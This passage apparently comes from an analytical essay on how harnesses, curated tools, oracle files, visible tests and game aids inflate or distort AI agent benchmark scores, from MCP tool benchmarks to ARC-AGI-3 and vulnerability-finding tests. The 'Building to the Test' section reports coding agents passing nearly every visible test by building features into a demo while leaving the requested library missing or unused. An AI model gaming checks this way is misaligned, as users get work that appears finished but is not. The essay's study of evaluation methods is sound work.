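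Some agents obtain the page's structure for themselves. *OSWorld 2.0* sends its models only screenshots but lets them run code, and GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its actions on code, programming interfaces and files. In about a third of the runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agent bypassed the visible interface, for instance by using the browser's programming tools to read information that the page didn't display. If the deployed agent will have the same access, using it is part of the agent's ability. If the deployed agent will have only a screen, mouse and keyboard, the evaluator has to block these routes as well as limit its input to screenshots.

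## Software and office agents given the right tools, files or tests

An office agent may have thousands of functions to choose from, and a coding agent may have thousands of files to look through. Many evaluations make the work easier by loading only the functions a task needs, showing the agent the files that a correct fix would change, or letting it run the tests that will later grade its work.

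### How tool-use tests narrow the choice

Most of the recent tests of tool use rely on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. In MCP, a program called a server offers the agent a group of related tools, such as ones for reading a calendar or querying a database. The agent normally gets the name, description and inputs of every tool as text in its prompt. In *MCPVerse*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 552 tools whose descriptions came to about 140,000 tokens, too many for most of the models they tested.

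Evaluators therefore often choose the tools themselves. The main scores in *MCP-Universe* (2025) come from agents connected only to the servers relevant to each task. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gives agents less help, showing them between 6 and 37 tools per task, of which only two to eight are needed and the rest are plausible distractors. The best of 20 models passed 82.2% of the tasks. Bandi and colleagues didn't run the same tasks without distractors or with all 220 of their tools, so we don't know how much their selection raised the score.

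The selection also affects which kinds of failure appear. About 63% of failures on MCP-Atlas came from reasoning errors, such as stopping too early or combining results wrongly, and the rest came from tool calls. In *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), agents had to search 527 tools, and the search software caused nearly half of the failures of two Claude models. For example, a search for a tool that converts a YouTube video to MP3 can miss one whose description mentions extracting audio tracks. The two benchmarks differ in models and tasks, but a test can't measure how often searching fails if most of the searching has already been done for the agent.

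### The ceiling set by search

Retrieval recall is the share of the needed tools that a search returns. It limits an agent's score, especially when a task needs several tools. If a search finds each needed tool 90% of the time, independently, it finds all the tools for a four-tool task only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Even a perfect agent then can't score above 66% on such tasks unless some can be solved another way.

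Real searches do worse. In *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively*, Mazhar, Maekawa and Bhutani (2026) tested a search method that found 57% of the needed tools on one set of retail tasks. It found a complete set of tools for only 83 of the 327 tasks (25%).

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 150 tasks with different ways of choosing the tools. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed in a single attempt. Each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

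| Tools the agent could use | Tasks with every needed tool | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | MiniMax M3 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8, including the needed ones | 100% | 37.3% | 42.7% | 44.0% | 54.0% |
| 4 found by search | 36.7% | 16.7% | 21.3% | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| 8 found by search | 48.0% | 21.3% | 24.7% | 24.0% | 30.7% |
| 32 found by search | 75.3% | 28.7% | 34.7% | 36.7% | 40.0% |
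| All 1,168 | 100% | – | – | 36.0% | – |

They also repeated the eight-tool search under a stricter rule, which counts a task as solved only if three attempts in a row succeed. The search returned every needed tool for 48.0% of tasks, and the Qwen model solved 52.8% of those, which made its overall score 25.3%. Of 1,905 single attempts at tasks with a needed tool missing, one succeeded. A missing tool would be somewhat less of a barrier in real use, because the scoring doesn't accept any route to the goal that the benchmark hasn't recorded.

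Multiplying the curated score by 48.0% underestimates the actual score, as the same shortcut did for the robot that couldn't see small objects. It predicts 25.9% for Qwen's single attempts, but the actual score was 30.7%, and it is also too low for the other three models. When a task needs few tools, the tools are easier to find and the task is easier to do.

Every model used the same search software, so it didn't favour one model over another, the way a perception oracle can, but it did shrink the differences between them. The best and worst models were 16.7 points apart with the curated tools and 6.0 points apart with four tools found by search. A buyer who saw only the second result might wrongly conclude that the choice of model hardly matters.

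Models with similar recall can still differ in how often they succeed. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each found about 87% of the expected tools in a set of 511, but their success rates differed by roughly 15 points.

### Too many tools

Showing the agent every tool ensures that the ones it needs are available, but makes choosing among them harder. MiniMax M3 fell from 44% with the curated tools to 36% with all 1,168. The eight-tool search lowered its score by 20 points, so missing tools hurt performance more than surplus ones.

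In other tests, too, models did worse when given more tools. According to *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), a model given every tool at once picked the right one 92.4% of the time from 15 tools and 78.2% of the time from 640. When the MCP-Universe researchers connected seven servers with 94 tools, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on map and navigation tasks fell from 22.2% to 11.1%. But that is a difference of only five tasks, and the other drops they report in the text are even smaller.

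GPT-5 had the largest drop in MCPVerse, from 68.1% with only the tools each task needed to 23.4% with more than 220. Most of that drop may come from a workaround. OpenAI's interface accepted at most 128 tools, so Lei and colleagues pasted the tool descriptions into the prompt and had the model write its calls as text. The same workaround cut Claude Sonnet 4's score with the larger set from 62.4% to 15.1%. A firm could avoid the workaround by connecting fewer tools.

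### When the supplied tools aren't the best ones

The "correct" tools in a benchmark are the ones that an annotator or a recorded solution used, and other tools may work better. *ToolLLM* (2023), an early system for calling more than 16,000 online functions, did better with five functions found by search than with the reference set, because the search sometimes found a better substitute. In MCPVerse, one Qwen model's score rose from 44.8% with the minimal tools to 53.2% with more than 220, then fell to 31.6% with all 552. Extra tools gave agents other options when they got stuck. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 failed one task with the minimal set because it sent a setting in the wrong format. With the larger set, it made the same mistake but then fetched the data with a different tool.

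Mazhar and colleagues found both patterns in one experiment with recent models. They compared agents given only the reference tools with agents that used the paper's search method on a catalogue of 1,897 tools.

| Model | PlanBench-XL, tools supplied | PlanBench-XL, search | MCP-Atlas, tools supplied | MCP-Atlas, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 76.0 | 22.7 | 66.5 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 37.3 | 72.2 | 89.8 |
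| GLM-5.3 Flash | 100.0 | 38.7 | 78.1 | 81.5 |

Many of the retail tasks in PlanBench-XL need a long chain of tools. To find when a refund was completed, the agent has to start with a shipment number and find the order, the return request, the internal review and the refund record before it can look up the time. The later tools have little in common with the wording of the request, so a search based on that wording misses them. The scoring may also widen the gap, since a correct answer counts only if the agent also called the reference tools.

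On MCP-Atlas, two of the three models did better when they had to search for tools. Some of the gain probably comes from the search method, which also lets an agent try several data sources separately and keep only the useful results. Agents with supplied tools didn't have this help. Each score covers only 75 tasks, so the small differences could be chance, but the 60-point gaps on PlanBench-XL are too large for that.

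### Files: the SWE-bench oracle

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues released SWE-bench in 2023. It gives a model a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model has to write a change to the code. Hidden tests then check whether the change works.

A whole project didn't fit into a prompt, so the researchers chose which files the model would see. In the "oracle" setting, they showed it the files that the developers' fix had changed. In the other, a keyword search picked files whose text resembled the issue report. Claude 2 solved 4.8% of the tasks with the oracle and about 2% with the search. In almost half of the tasks, the search returned none of the files that the developers had changed.

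The oracle, which provided the files that the fix changes, more than doubled the score to 4.8%. That was still very low because the models of 2023 were bad at writing the fix as well as finding the place for it. Those files also aren't always enough to understand the bug, and an agent that can open other files might do better without being told where to look.

Coding agents now usually get the whole project and a command line, and find the relevant files themselves. Most headline scores therefore no longer rely on the oracle, although some security tests still isolate the flawed code. Other conditions are harder to check. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists scores that companies reported on SWE-bench Pro in 2026, and many of the reports don't state a token or turn limit, so a reader can't tell whether an agent with an ordinary budget would do as well.

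### Tests: the data table that passed

Benchmarks of this kind normally hide the grading tests until the agent has finished. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied what happens when the agent can run the tests as it works. They asked GitHub's Copilot coding agent to rebuild a data table with sortable, selectable rows and resizable columns. The original used React, a framework for building web pages. The new version had to use another framework, Angular, and be a library that other programmers could build into their own applications.

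The researchers graded the result with 222 tests of the table's behaviour. They ran the agent three times with each of two models under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total. When the agent had access to the tests, it could see their names and whether each one passed, but not their code.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7, tests passed | GPT-5.5, tests passed | Runs with part of the library missing or unused |
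|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 165, 177, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Access, with a warning not to treat the tests as the goal | 222, 222, 222 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 6 |
| Access, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 221, 222 | 5 of 6 |

Eleven of the 12 runs with access passed at least 221 tests. In the other, which passed 161, the agent never ran them.

The scores don't show whether the agent built the library. A table's sorting is visible only when an application displays the table, so the tests ran on a small demo application. In seven runs, the agent wrote some or all of the sorting, selection and other behaviour directly into the demo, and the matching part of the library was either missing or unused. One run passed 221 tests with a single 1,758-line file and no library, even though the instructions in every condition asked for reusable parts.

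Ma and colleagues disabled the library's code and reran the tests to confirm that a demo could pass without it. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed because the demo had its own copy of the code. In a Claude run that did use its library, 12 of the 29 failed.

But access to the tests also helped. In four of its six runs with access, Claude passed all 222 tests with a library that the demo actually used. Its best run without access passed 189. For a firm that has such tests, this is a real improvement in the product. Even these runs left out things the tests didn't check, such as the file needed to publish the library and any tests written by Claude itself.

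The experiment used one task and three runs per combination, so it can't show how common the problem is, and the difference between Claude and GPT-5.5 could easily change on another task. It does show that an agent can pass nearly every test without delivering what the user asked for.

Visible tests can also inflate a score when the agent builds the right kind of thing. In *The Code of Theseus* (2026), agents that rebuilt software libraries passed about half of the tests they could see but only 34–36% of those held back. The held-back tests may have been harder, which could explain some of the difference. In the same study, giving agents the library's requirements and architecture did not clearly change the held-back score.

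### When the help is fair

A firm that wants an agent to process refunds can connect it to the dozen functions its refund staff use, and a test with a small tool set then matches the agent the firm will have. But the firm chooses those tools once for the whole job, while MCP-Universe and MCP-Atlas choose them separately for each task, which gives away part of the solution. MCPVerse's middle setting, which loads every tool that any of its tasks needs, is closer to what a firm would do.

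Showing the agent the right files is fair if the developers who use it will tell it where the bug is, but not if it is supposed to work through incoming bug reports by itself.

Whether visible tests are privileged help depends on whether they would exist before the work starts. A firm rewriting working software, as in the data-table task, can often reuse or adapt the old version's tests. When a firm fixes a bug, usually nobody has written a test for the fix yet, and the existing tests mainly show whether the agent has broken something else. An evaluator who lets the agent run the tests written for the real fix therefore gives it privileged help.

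Some coding products now run a project's own tests before reporting a task as done. The blog post *The Check Becomes the Spec* recommends holding back some tests until the end, then using the finished library as an outside programmer would. The second step matters more in a case like the data table, because more hidden tests of the same demo could also have passed, while loading the library into a new application would have tested the code the user had asked for.

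## Games and puzzles: Pokémon and ARC-AGI-3

Long games test an agent's memory as well as its judgement. Over thousands of moves, the agent has to see where the walls are, remember what it has tried and notice when it is repeating itself. A harness can do much of this for the agent, or it can make the game harder by discarding what the agent has worked out.

### Gemini and Claude play Pokémon

Pokémon Red and Blue are nearly identical Game Boy games in which the player explores towns, caves and mazes and uses captured creatures to fight battles. David Hershey of Anthropic built a harness for Claude and streamed its attempts at Red. This inspired Joel Z, a software engineer with no ties to Google, to build one for Gemini and stream its attempts at Blue. In April 2025, Gemini had progressed nearly twice as far after about 68,000 actions as Claude had after about 215,000.

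Bradshaw (2025), in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon*, argued that nobody could tell which model was better, even though that result looks like a clear win for Gemini. Both models were bad at reading the pixelated screen, and their harnesses made up for it in different ways. The table draws on Bradshaw's comparison, readers' comments on it, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), and a later review of Pokémon harnesses by the blogger qingze, in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*.

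| | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Screenshot with a coordinate grid, plus facts from the game's memory | Screenshot with more detailed labels, partly from the game's memory |
| Map | No text map | Text map of every explored square, with a count of visits |
| Getting around | Tool that walks to a chosen square on the screen | Second copy of Gemini that plans routes, even across a whole explored area |
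| Other helpers | Second copy of Claude that helps keep the notes in order | Copies of Gemini that look for mistakes every 25 turns and plan boulder puzzles |

Joel Z also kept changing the harness during the run. On 14 April he added the route planner, which got Gemini through a maze it had failed to solve. He said the run was not evidence that Gemini played better than Claude. Without a polished harness, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all struggled to get out of the player's bedroom, the first screen of the game.

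*Gemini 2.5* includes a fairer comparison, which ran different Gemini models in the same harness and found that the choice of model had a strong effect. So both the model and the harness mattered, but in the public race, Claude and Gemini differed in both.

Gemini finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red a year later. According to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), Gemini had by then also finished with progressively weaker harnesses. About two months before Claude's win, Gemini finished without the text map, the ready-made helpers or the data showing which squares were walkable, though it could still write its own route-finding code. With roughly similar help, the two models therefore finished about two months apart rather than a year.

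Even the step counts for different Claude models aren't comparable. Hershey let Opus 4.7 press more buttons per step and gave it tools to zoom in and save screenshots. He had also removed earlier aids, including the second copy of Claude. A controlled test would need at least ten playthroughs, by Bradshaw's estimate, and could take a year, by which time there would be new models to test.

### FireRed from screenshots

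In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announced that Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, from raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or data from the game's memory. GPT-5.6 Sol has also finished FireRed with a vision-only harness, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). These models no longer needed the aids that made the 2025 runs so hard to compare.

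Anthropic published no step count, cost or number of attempts, so qingze built a similar harness and tried to repeat the start of the run. Each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and could only press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, it replaced its recent history with a summary. The game kept running while the model was thinking. Fable 5 won the first of the game's eight badges after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. This is one run of a small part of the game, but it supports Anthropic's claim that the model can play from the screen.

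Fable 5 also evidently had help from walkthroughs in its training data, although the prompt included an instruction not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games. The game first mentioned an item called Oak's Parcel 141 turns after Fable 5 had written in its reasoning that it would have to collect the item. The model also correctly predicted which creature its rival would choose. The harness supplied no map, but the model already had a fair idea of the route. A player with only the screen would have to explore more, so the result is weaker evidence of how Fable 5 would handle an unfamiliar game.

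### The games and the score in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is designed to prevent this by using games that no one has written about. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an in-house studio built the games to need no language or cultural knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects, shapes and gravity. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can use a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to work out both by playing.

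Nothing in an ARC-AGI-3 game moves until the agent acts. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. Later levels combine ideas introduced in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the studio kept only games that at least two of them finished. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition.

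The score measures how few actions an agent needs compared with a person. If a strong but typical human tester finishes a level in h actions and the agent takes a, then:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. A game's score is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, so speed on the early levels can't make up for missing the later ones. The overall score is the average across games.

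An agent that finishes the first three levels of a six-level game at human speed scores 29%, because those levels carry 6 of the 21 points of weight. If it takes twice as many actions on each level, it scores 7%. A low score can therefore mean that an agent was slow or that it got stuck. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

This makes memory especially valuable, because an agent that forgets a rule has to use more actions to find it again, and the score squares that loss.

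### The rule against custom harnesses

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best models scored less than 1% on the semi-private games, with Claude Opus 4.6 leading at 0.50%. The models knew from a short prompt only that they were in a game, that they should try to win, and that their replies would carry over to the next turn. They had no tools, unless their providers ran some behind the interface.

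The ARC Prize Foundation banned custom harnesses from its official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard because people can put a lot of their own intelligence into one. To demonstrate this, it released a "harness" that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. A less extreme harness might tell the agent what to look for, or break the job into steps that suit these games. The foundation wanted to measure how a model handles problems that no one has prepared it for, so for that purpose any such preparation is privileged help. It set up a separate community leaderboard for harnesses.

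The foundation's main evidence came from a test with researchers at Duke University and elsewhere. The researchers built harnesses with access to only three public games, and the foundation then ran the harnesses on the rest. In a version of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with the one from Duke. In BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that gains from a harness on familiar games don't carry over to unfamiliar ones. The TR87 and BP35 results don't support that very well, because neither game is among the three the paper says the researchers had. If that is right, both games were unfamiliar, and the harness carried over to one but not the other.

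BP35 may also simply be hard. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, in a different harness, scored 69.2% on TR87 and 0.2% on BP35. The Duke team later tested a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, with a successor to its harness. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 97.4% on the 25 public games, counting the better run for games the team ran twice. With that average, no game's score can be below 35%, so Fable 5 must have made real progress on BP35, though that game alone cost $298.

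Other evidence suggests that the Duke approach works on games its users haven't seen. ARC Prize (2026) gave the first milestone prize in its competition, which uses the fully private games, to a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. The organisers describe the method as similar to Duke's. The win doesn't mean the score was high, but the method had some use outside the public set.

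### Symbolica's 36%

Symbolica's harness scored 36.08% on the public games on launch day. It finished 7 of the 25 games and 113 of 182 levels. One copy of Opus 4.6 directed others that explored, formed theories, tested them and carried out solutions. Symbolica compared the harness's score with 0.2% for the same model without it.

In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a Hacker News discussion, lairv pointed out that the developers had said the harness wasn't specific to the benchmark. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told people to read the prompts. A former developer of Symbolica's software distinguished the general toolkit from the instructions for using it on these games. He thought any harness should explain how best to use its tools.

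Both descriptions can be right. The toolkit could serve many purposes, but the score also depended on instructions written for this benchmark. The score is a fair measure of what a team can achieve when it prepares Opus 4.6 for a known kind of puzzle, though it is weak evidence of how the model would do without that preparation, which is what the foundation wanted to know.

Other people in the discussion objected that Symbolica had compared its score on public games with official scores on harder, private ones. The launch paper calls the public games easier, but ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now says they are harder than the semi-private games and that models are expected to score lower on them. Under either description, the sets differ in difficulty, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

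### What the official harness threw away

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games. This seemed odd for a model that had finished Pokémon FireRed, so OpenAI looked at how the harness handled the model's memory and found two problems.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, a board takes up 4,096 characters, so the limit leaves room for about 40 boards. With GPT-5.5, Fox and colleagues' agent typically needed more than 150 actions to finish even the shortest games it completed consistently, so the model would have lost its earliest observations long before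 the end.

OpenAI turned on two general settings that it uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's earlier thinking in the conversation. The second, compaction, summarises a conversation when it gets too long instead of cutting off the beginning. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and used about a sixth as many output tokens.

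The official harness had a scaffolding gap of −25 points for a claim about how the model would do in Codex. OpenAI published only the combined effect, so it isn't clear how much each setting contributed. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the same oversight could hide a real risk.

The result also led to a doubtful ranking. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the first score is for the public games and the second is for the semi-private ones. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the choice of games could easily account for the difference.

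### The full log and the tools to search it

Fox and colleagues took a different approach to the memory problem with PRO-LONG, the successor to the Duke harness. It writes every action and board to a file that the agent can search with code. They compared PRO-LONG with the same coding agent without the log. They limited each game to 500 actions and, in the main comparison, averaged GPT-5.5's results over five runs.

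| What GPT-5.5 had | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Full set of coding tools, no log | 24.0% |
| Log, can only read files | 23.1% |
| Log, plus text search | 27.2% |
| Log, plus text search and Python | 38.3% |
| Log and full set of coding tools | 41.2% |

The log raised the score of an agent with all the tools by 17 points. An agent that could only read the log did no better than one with tools and no log. The benefit of each depends on the other, so removing only the log would change the score by different amounts depending on which tools the agent had. With Python, agents could test their theories against the log. One wrote a simulator of the game, replayed its past moves through it and corrected a rule when the predictions didn't match the log.

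GPT-5.5's official score was 0.4%, though this was on the semi-private games and the harnesses also differ in many ways. Even the version without a log scored far higher, so the log alone can't explain most of the difference between 0.4% and 41.2%.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize has since started reporting results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every provider and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and are all for the semi-private games.

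| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The headline comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses the best result from each column, at different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. Effort affects scores greatly with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. One likely explanation is that extra thinking helps the model recover what it would have remembered with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every effort level, so their higher scores didn't come from a bigger budget.

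These results are much stronger evidence than a high score on the public games, because outsiders can't study the semi-private ones. At max effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra finished 96% of levels in fewer actions than the median human tester who completed them. A reader who had only the Standard score would think Astra still failed much of the benchmark.

### One interface or the product's own settings

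ARC Prize still wants the Standard harness because the harness gives every model the same interface, and because ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. It also wants a fair comparison with people. When it tested Astra with PRO-LONG, it pointed out that its human testers had no way to write and run code.

OpenAI argues that a benchmark should use the same settings people use when they run the model. It trains its models to keep their reasoning throughout a conversation, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests them under conditions that are rare in its products.

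For a company that will use OpenAI's settings, the Provider Adapter score is clearly the better guide. The Standard score is better suited to claims about how well a model works from visible notes alone. It is less convincing as a neutral way to rank models because the interface, though the same for all of them, probably disadvantages a model that keeps most of its plans in hidden reasoning more than one that writes them down. The comparison with people is also uneven, since human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

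### The 99.95% for Opus 5

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* contrasts that score for Claude Opus 5 with the model's official 30.16%. This comparison resembles Astra's but is much less informative, because the two scores appear to come from different sets of games. The post says the agent wrote 734 scripts "across 25 games", which is the size of the public set. The official score, listed in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), comes from the semi-private leaderboard.

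The difference of almost 70 points therefore combines the effects of the harness and the games. The public games had also been online for about four months when Opus 5 came out, so its training data may have included material about them. The harness probably helped a lot, as it did in the controlled comparison by Fox and colleagues, but we can't tell how much from these two scores.

The Strands harness combines a toolkit that developers use in production with PRO-LONG's log and procedure for submitting moves, which the team added for these games. Strands nonetheless describes the harness as the one developers use in production. As with Symbolica, the score came from both a general toolkit and a setup for one benchmark.

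### Chollet's line

The Decoder reports that, in response to OpenAI's results, Chollet ruled out harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every user of the provider's interface can turn on.

In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) had GPT-5.6 write manuals for the public games and gave them to Gemini 3.7 Flash, which then scored 96.42%. This is a clear case of privileged scaffolding because, although no human wrote the solutions, the manuals contained information about the games Gemini was about to play.

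| Help | Made for the benchmark? | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of human moves | Yes | 100%, public games |
| Manuals from an agent that had played the games | Yes | 96.42%, Gemini 3.7 Flash, public games |
| Symbolica's instructions and team of agents | Largely | 36.08%, Opus 4.6, public games |
| PRO-LONG's log and prompt | Partly | 97.4%, Fable 5, best of up to two runs, public games |
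| Strands toolkit with PRO-LONG's log | Partly | 99.95%, Opus 5, public games |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | No | 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games |

PRO-LONG is the hardest to classify. Its searchable log could help with almost any long task, but the prompt also includes the hints that a higher score means the agent has cleared a level, that most games limit the number of moves, and that the agent can parse the board by finding connected shapes. These hints rely on knowledge of the benchmark's format, so Chollet's rule excludes the harness as a whole. However, the agent without the log received the same hints, so they don't explain the log's 17-point benefit.

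Fox and colleagues also tested the log on NetHack, a dungeon game in which death ends the run. GPT-5.6 played five times in a row, and its best result averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, on a scale based on how often human players go on to win from the same point. This suggests the log is useful beyond ARC-AGI-3. But all five attempts used the same dungeon, so the log held information about a place the agent would explore again. The log helped only modestly on the first attempt, when the agent had no earlier games to consult. The larger gain over five attempts therefore depends partly on privileged information if it is used to predict performance in a new dungeon.

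Chollet's rule works well for an official leaderboard, where it is easier to ask what a harness was made for than to measure how widely it helps. It is less reliable as a guide to what an agent could do in practice, because a tool built for one benchmark may still work elsewhere. A better test is to try the tool on tasks its designers haven't seen.

The help that Chollet's rule excludes will also change over time. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper predicted that providers would build the best general ideas from custom harnesses into their own systems. If a provider offered a searchable log to every user, the help that the rule now excludes from PRO-LONG would become an ordinary setting. Chollet acknowledged that differences between providers' settings could make comparisons uneven, but he considers that acceptable as long as the settings and cost are clearly reported with each result.

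## Finding software flaws when the location is given

A security flaw can be in one function among many thousands. An agent searching for flaws has to decide where to look, notice what is wrong, and dismiss harmless code that looks suspicious. If a test gives the agent the flawed function, the agent no longer has to decide where to look. The SWE-bench oracle gave similar help by identifying the files to change. This kind of help became the subject of a public dispute in April 2026. Anthropic had announced a model that it would share only with selected partners because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws, and a security company replied that much cheaper models could spot the same flaws.

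### What Anthropic reported

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Developers had fixed fewer than 1% of them, so Anthropic could describe only a few publicly. Two of these became the main test cases in the dispute.

A 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system is entirely visible in one function, which checks the credentials on network requests. The function copies data into a fixed space without checking that it fits. To understand a 27-year-old flaw in the networking code of OpenBSD, another operating system, a reader has to combine three facts: a range check is missing, a comparison goes wrong when a counter wraps around, and the code wrongly assumes that a pointer is never empty.

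Anthropic's scaffold put the program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet. Claude first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. The researchers then started separate agents on different files, highest-rated first, and gave each a short prompt to find a vulnerability. Each agent could run the program to test its suspicions. At the end, another copy of Mythos Preview judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

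This scaffold narrowed the search considerably, but the model chose the files without knowing where the flaws were. Anyone with the model and the source code could rank files this way, so the ranking isn't privileged help when the claim is that the model can find new flaws.

The search of OpenBSD that found the 27-year-old flaw took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues pointed out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

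### AISLE's test on isolated functions

Stanislav Fort founded AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. Within two days of the announcement, Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported a test of eight cheap models, most of them small. Fort cut the flawed FreeBSD function out of its file and added some background, including that the length of the data comes from the network. Each model got one call and no tools. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

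The OpenBSD results varied much more. Fort graded the answers from A+ to F, and only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full explanation. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the OpenBSD code secure. The prompt also hinted at the least obvious part of the flaw by suggesting that the models consider wraparound.

Fort described the results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. Some coverage soon omitted this qualification. The headline of The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* presented small models as hunting the same bugs. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, said that AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's published examples, without mentioning in that sentence that the models had been given the relevant code.

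### The same function after the repair

After Fort published the results, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran most of the models on both versions, usually three times each. The models found the flaw in every run on the original code but did much worse on the repaired code.

| Model | Runs that called the repaired FreeBSD code safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
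|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Not tested | C+ |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 of 3 | F |

In 13 of 19 runs, the model reported a flaw that was no longer there. It most often argued that the length could be negative and so pass the new check, but the code stores the length in a form that can't be negative.

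The control matters because a program that answers "flawed" to everything would also have scored eight out of eight on the original function. GPT-OSS-120b told the two versions apart every time, so its success on the original is good evidence that it understood the code. Success there is much weaker evidence of understanding for GPT-OSS-20b, which never told them apart.

We can't use the 13 false alarms to estimate how often these models would be wrong across an operating system, because a repaired function looks almost the same as the flawed one, and most functions should be easier to clear. But the problem extends beyond this flaw. *Beyond True or False* (2026) tested ten models on pairs of flawed and repaired code, and fewer than 30% of the responses contained correct reasoning about both versions.

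### Whole files and single functions

Semgrep, which sells a code scanner, tested how much choosing the function for the models had helped. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it ran five models eight times each on the whole file containing each flaw, then eight times on the flawed function alone. Because the prompt referred to "the vulnerability", even the whole-file version revealed that the file contained a flaw.

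The table counts the runs in which the model's main finding was in the right function and explained at least part of how the flaw works.

| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
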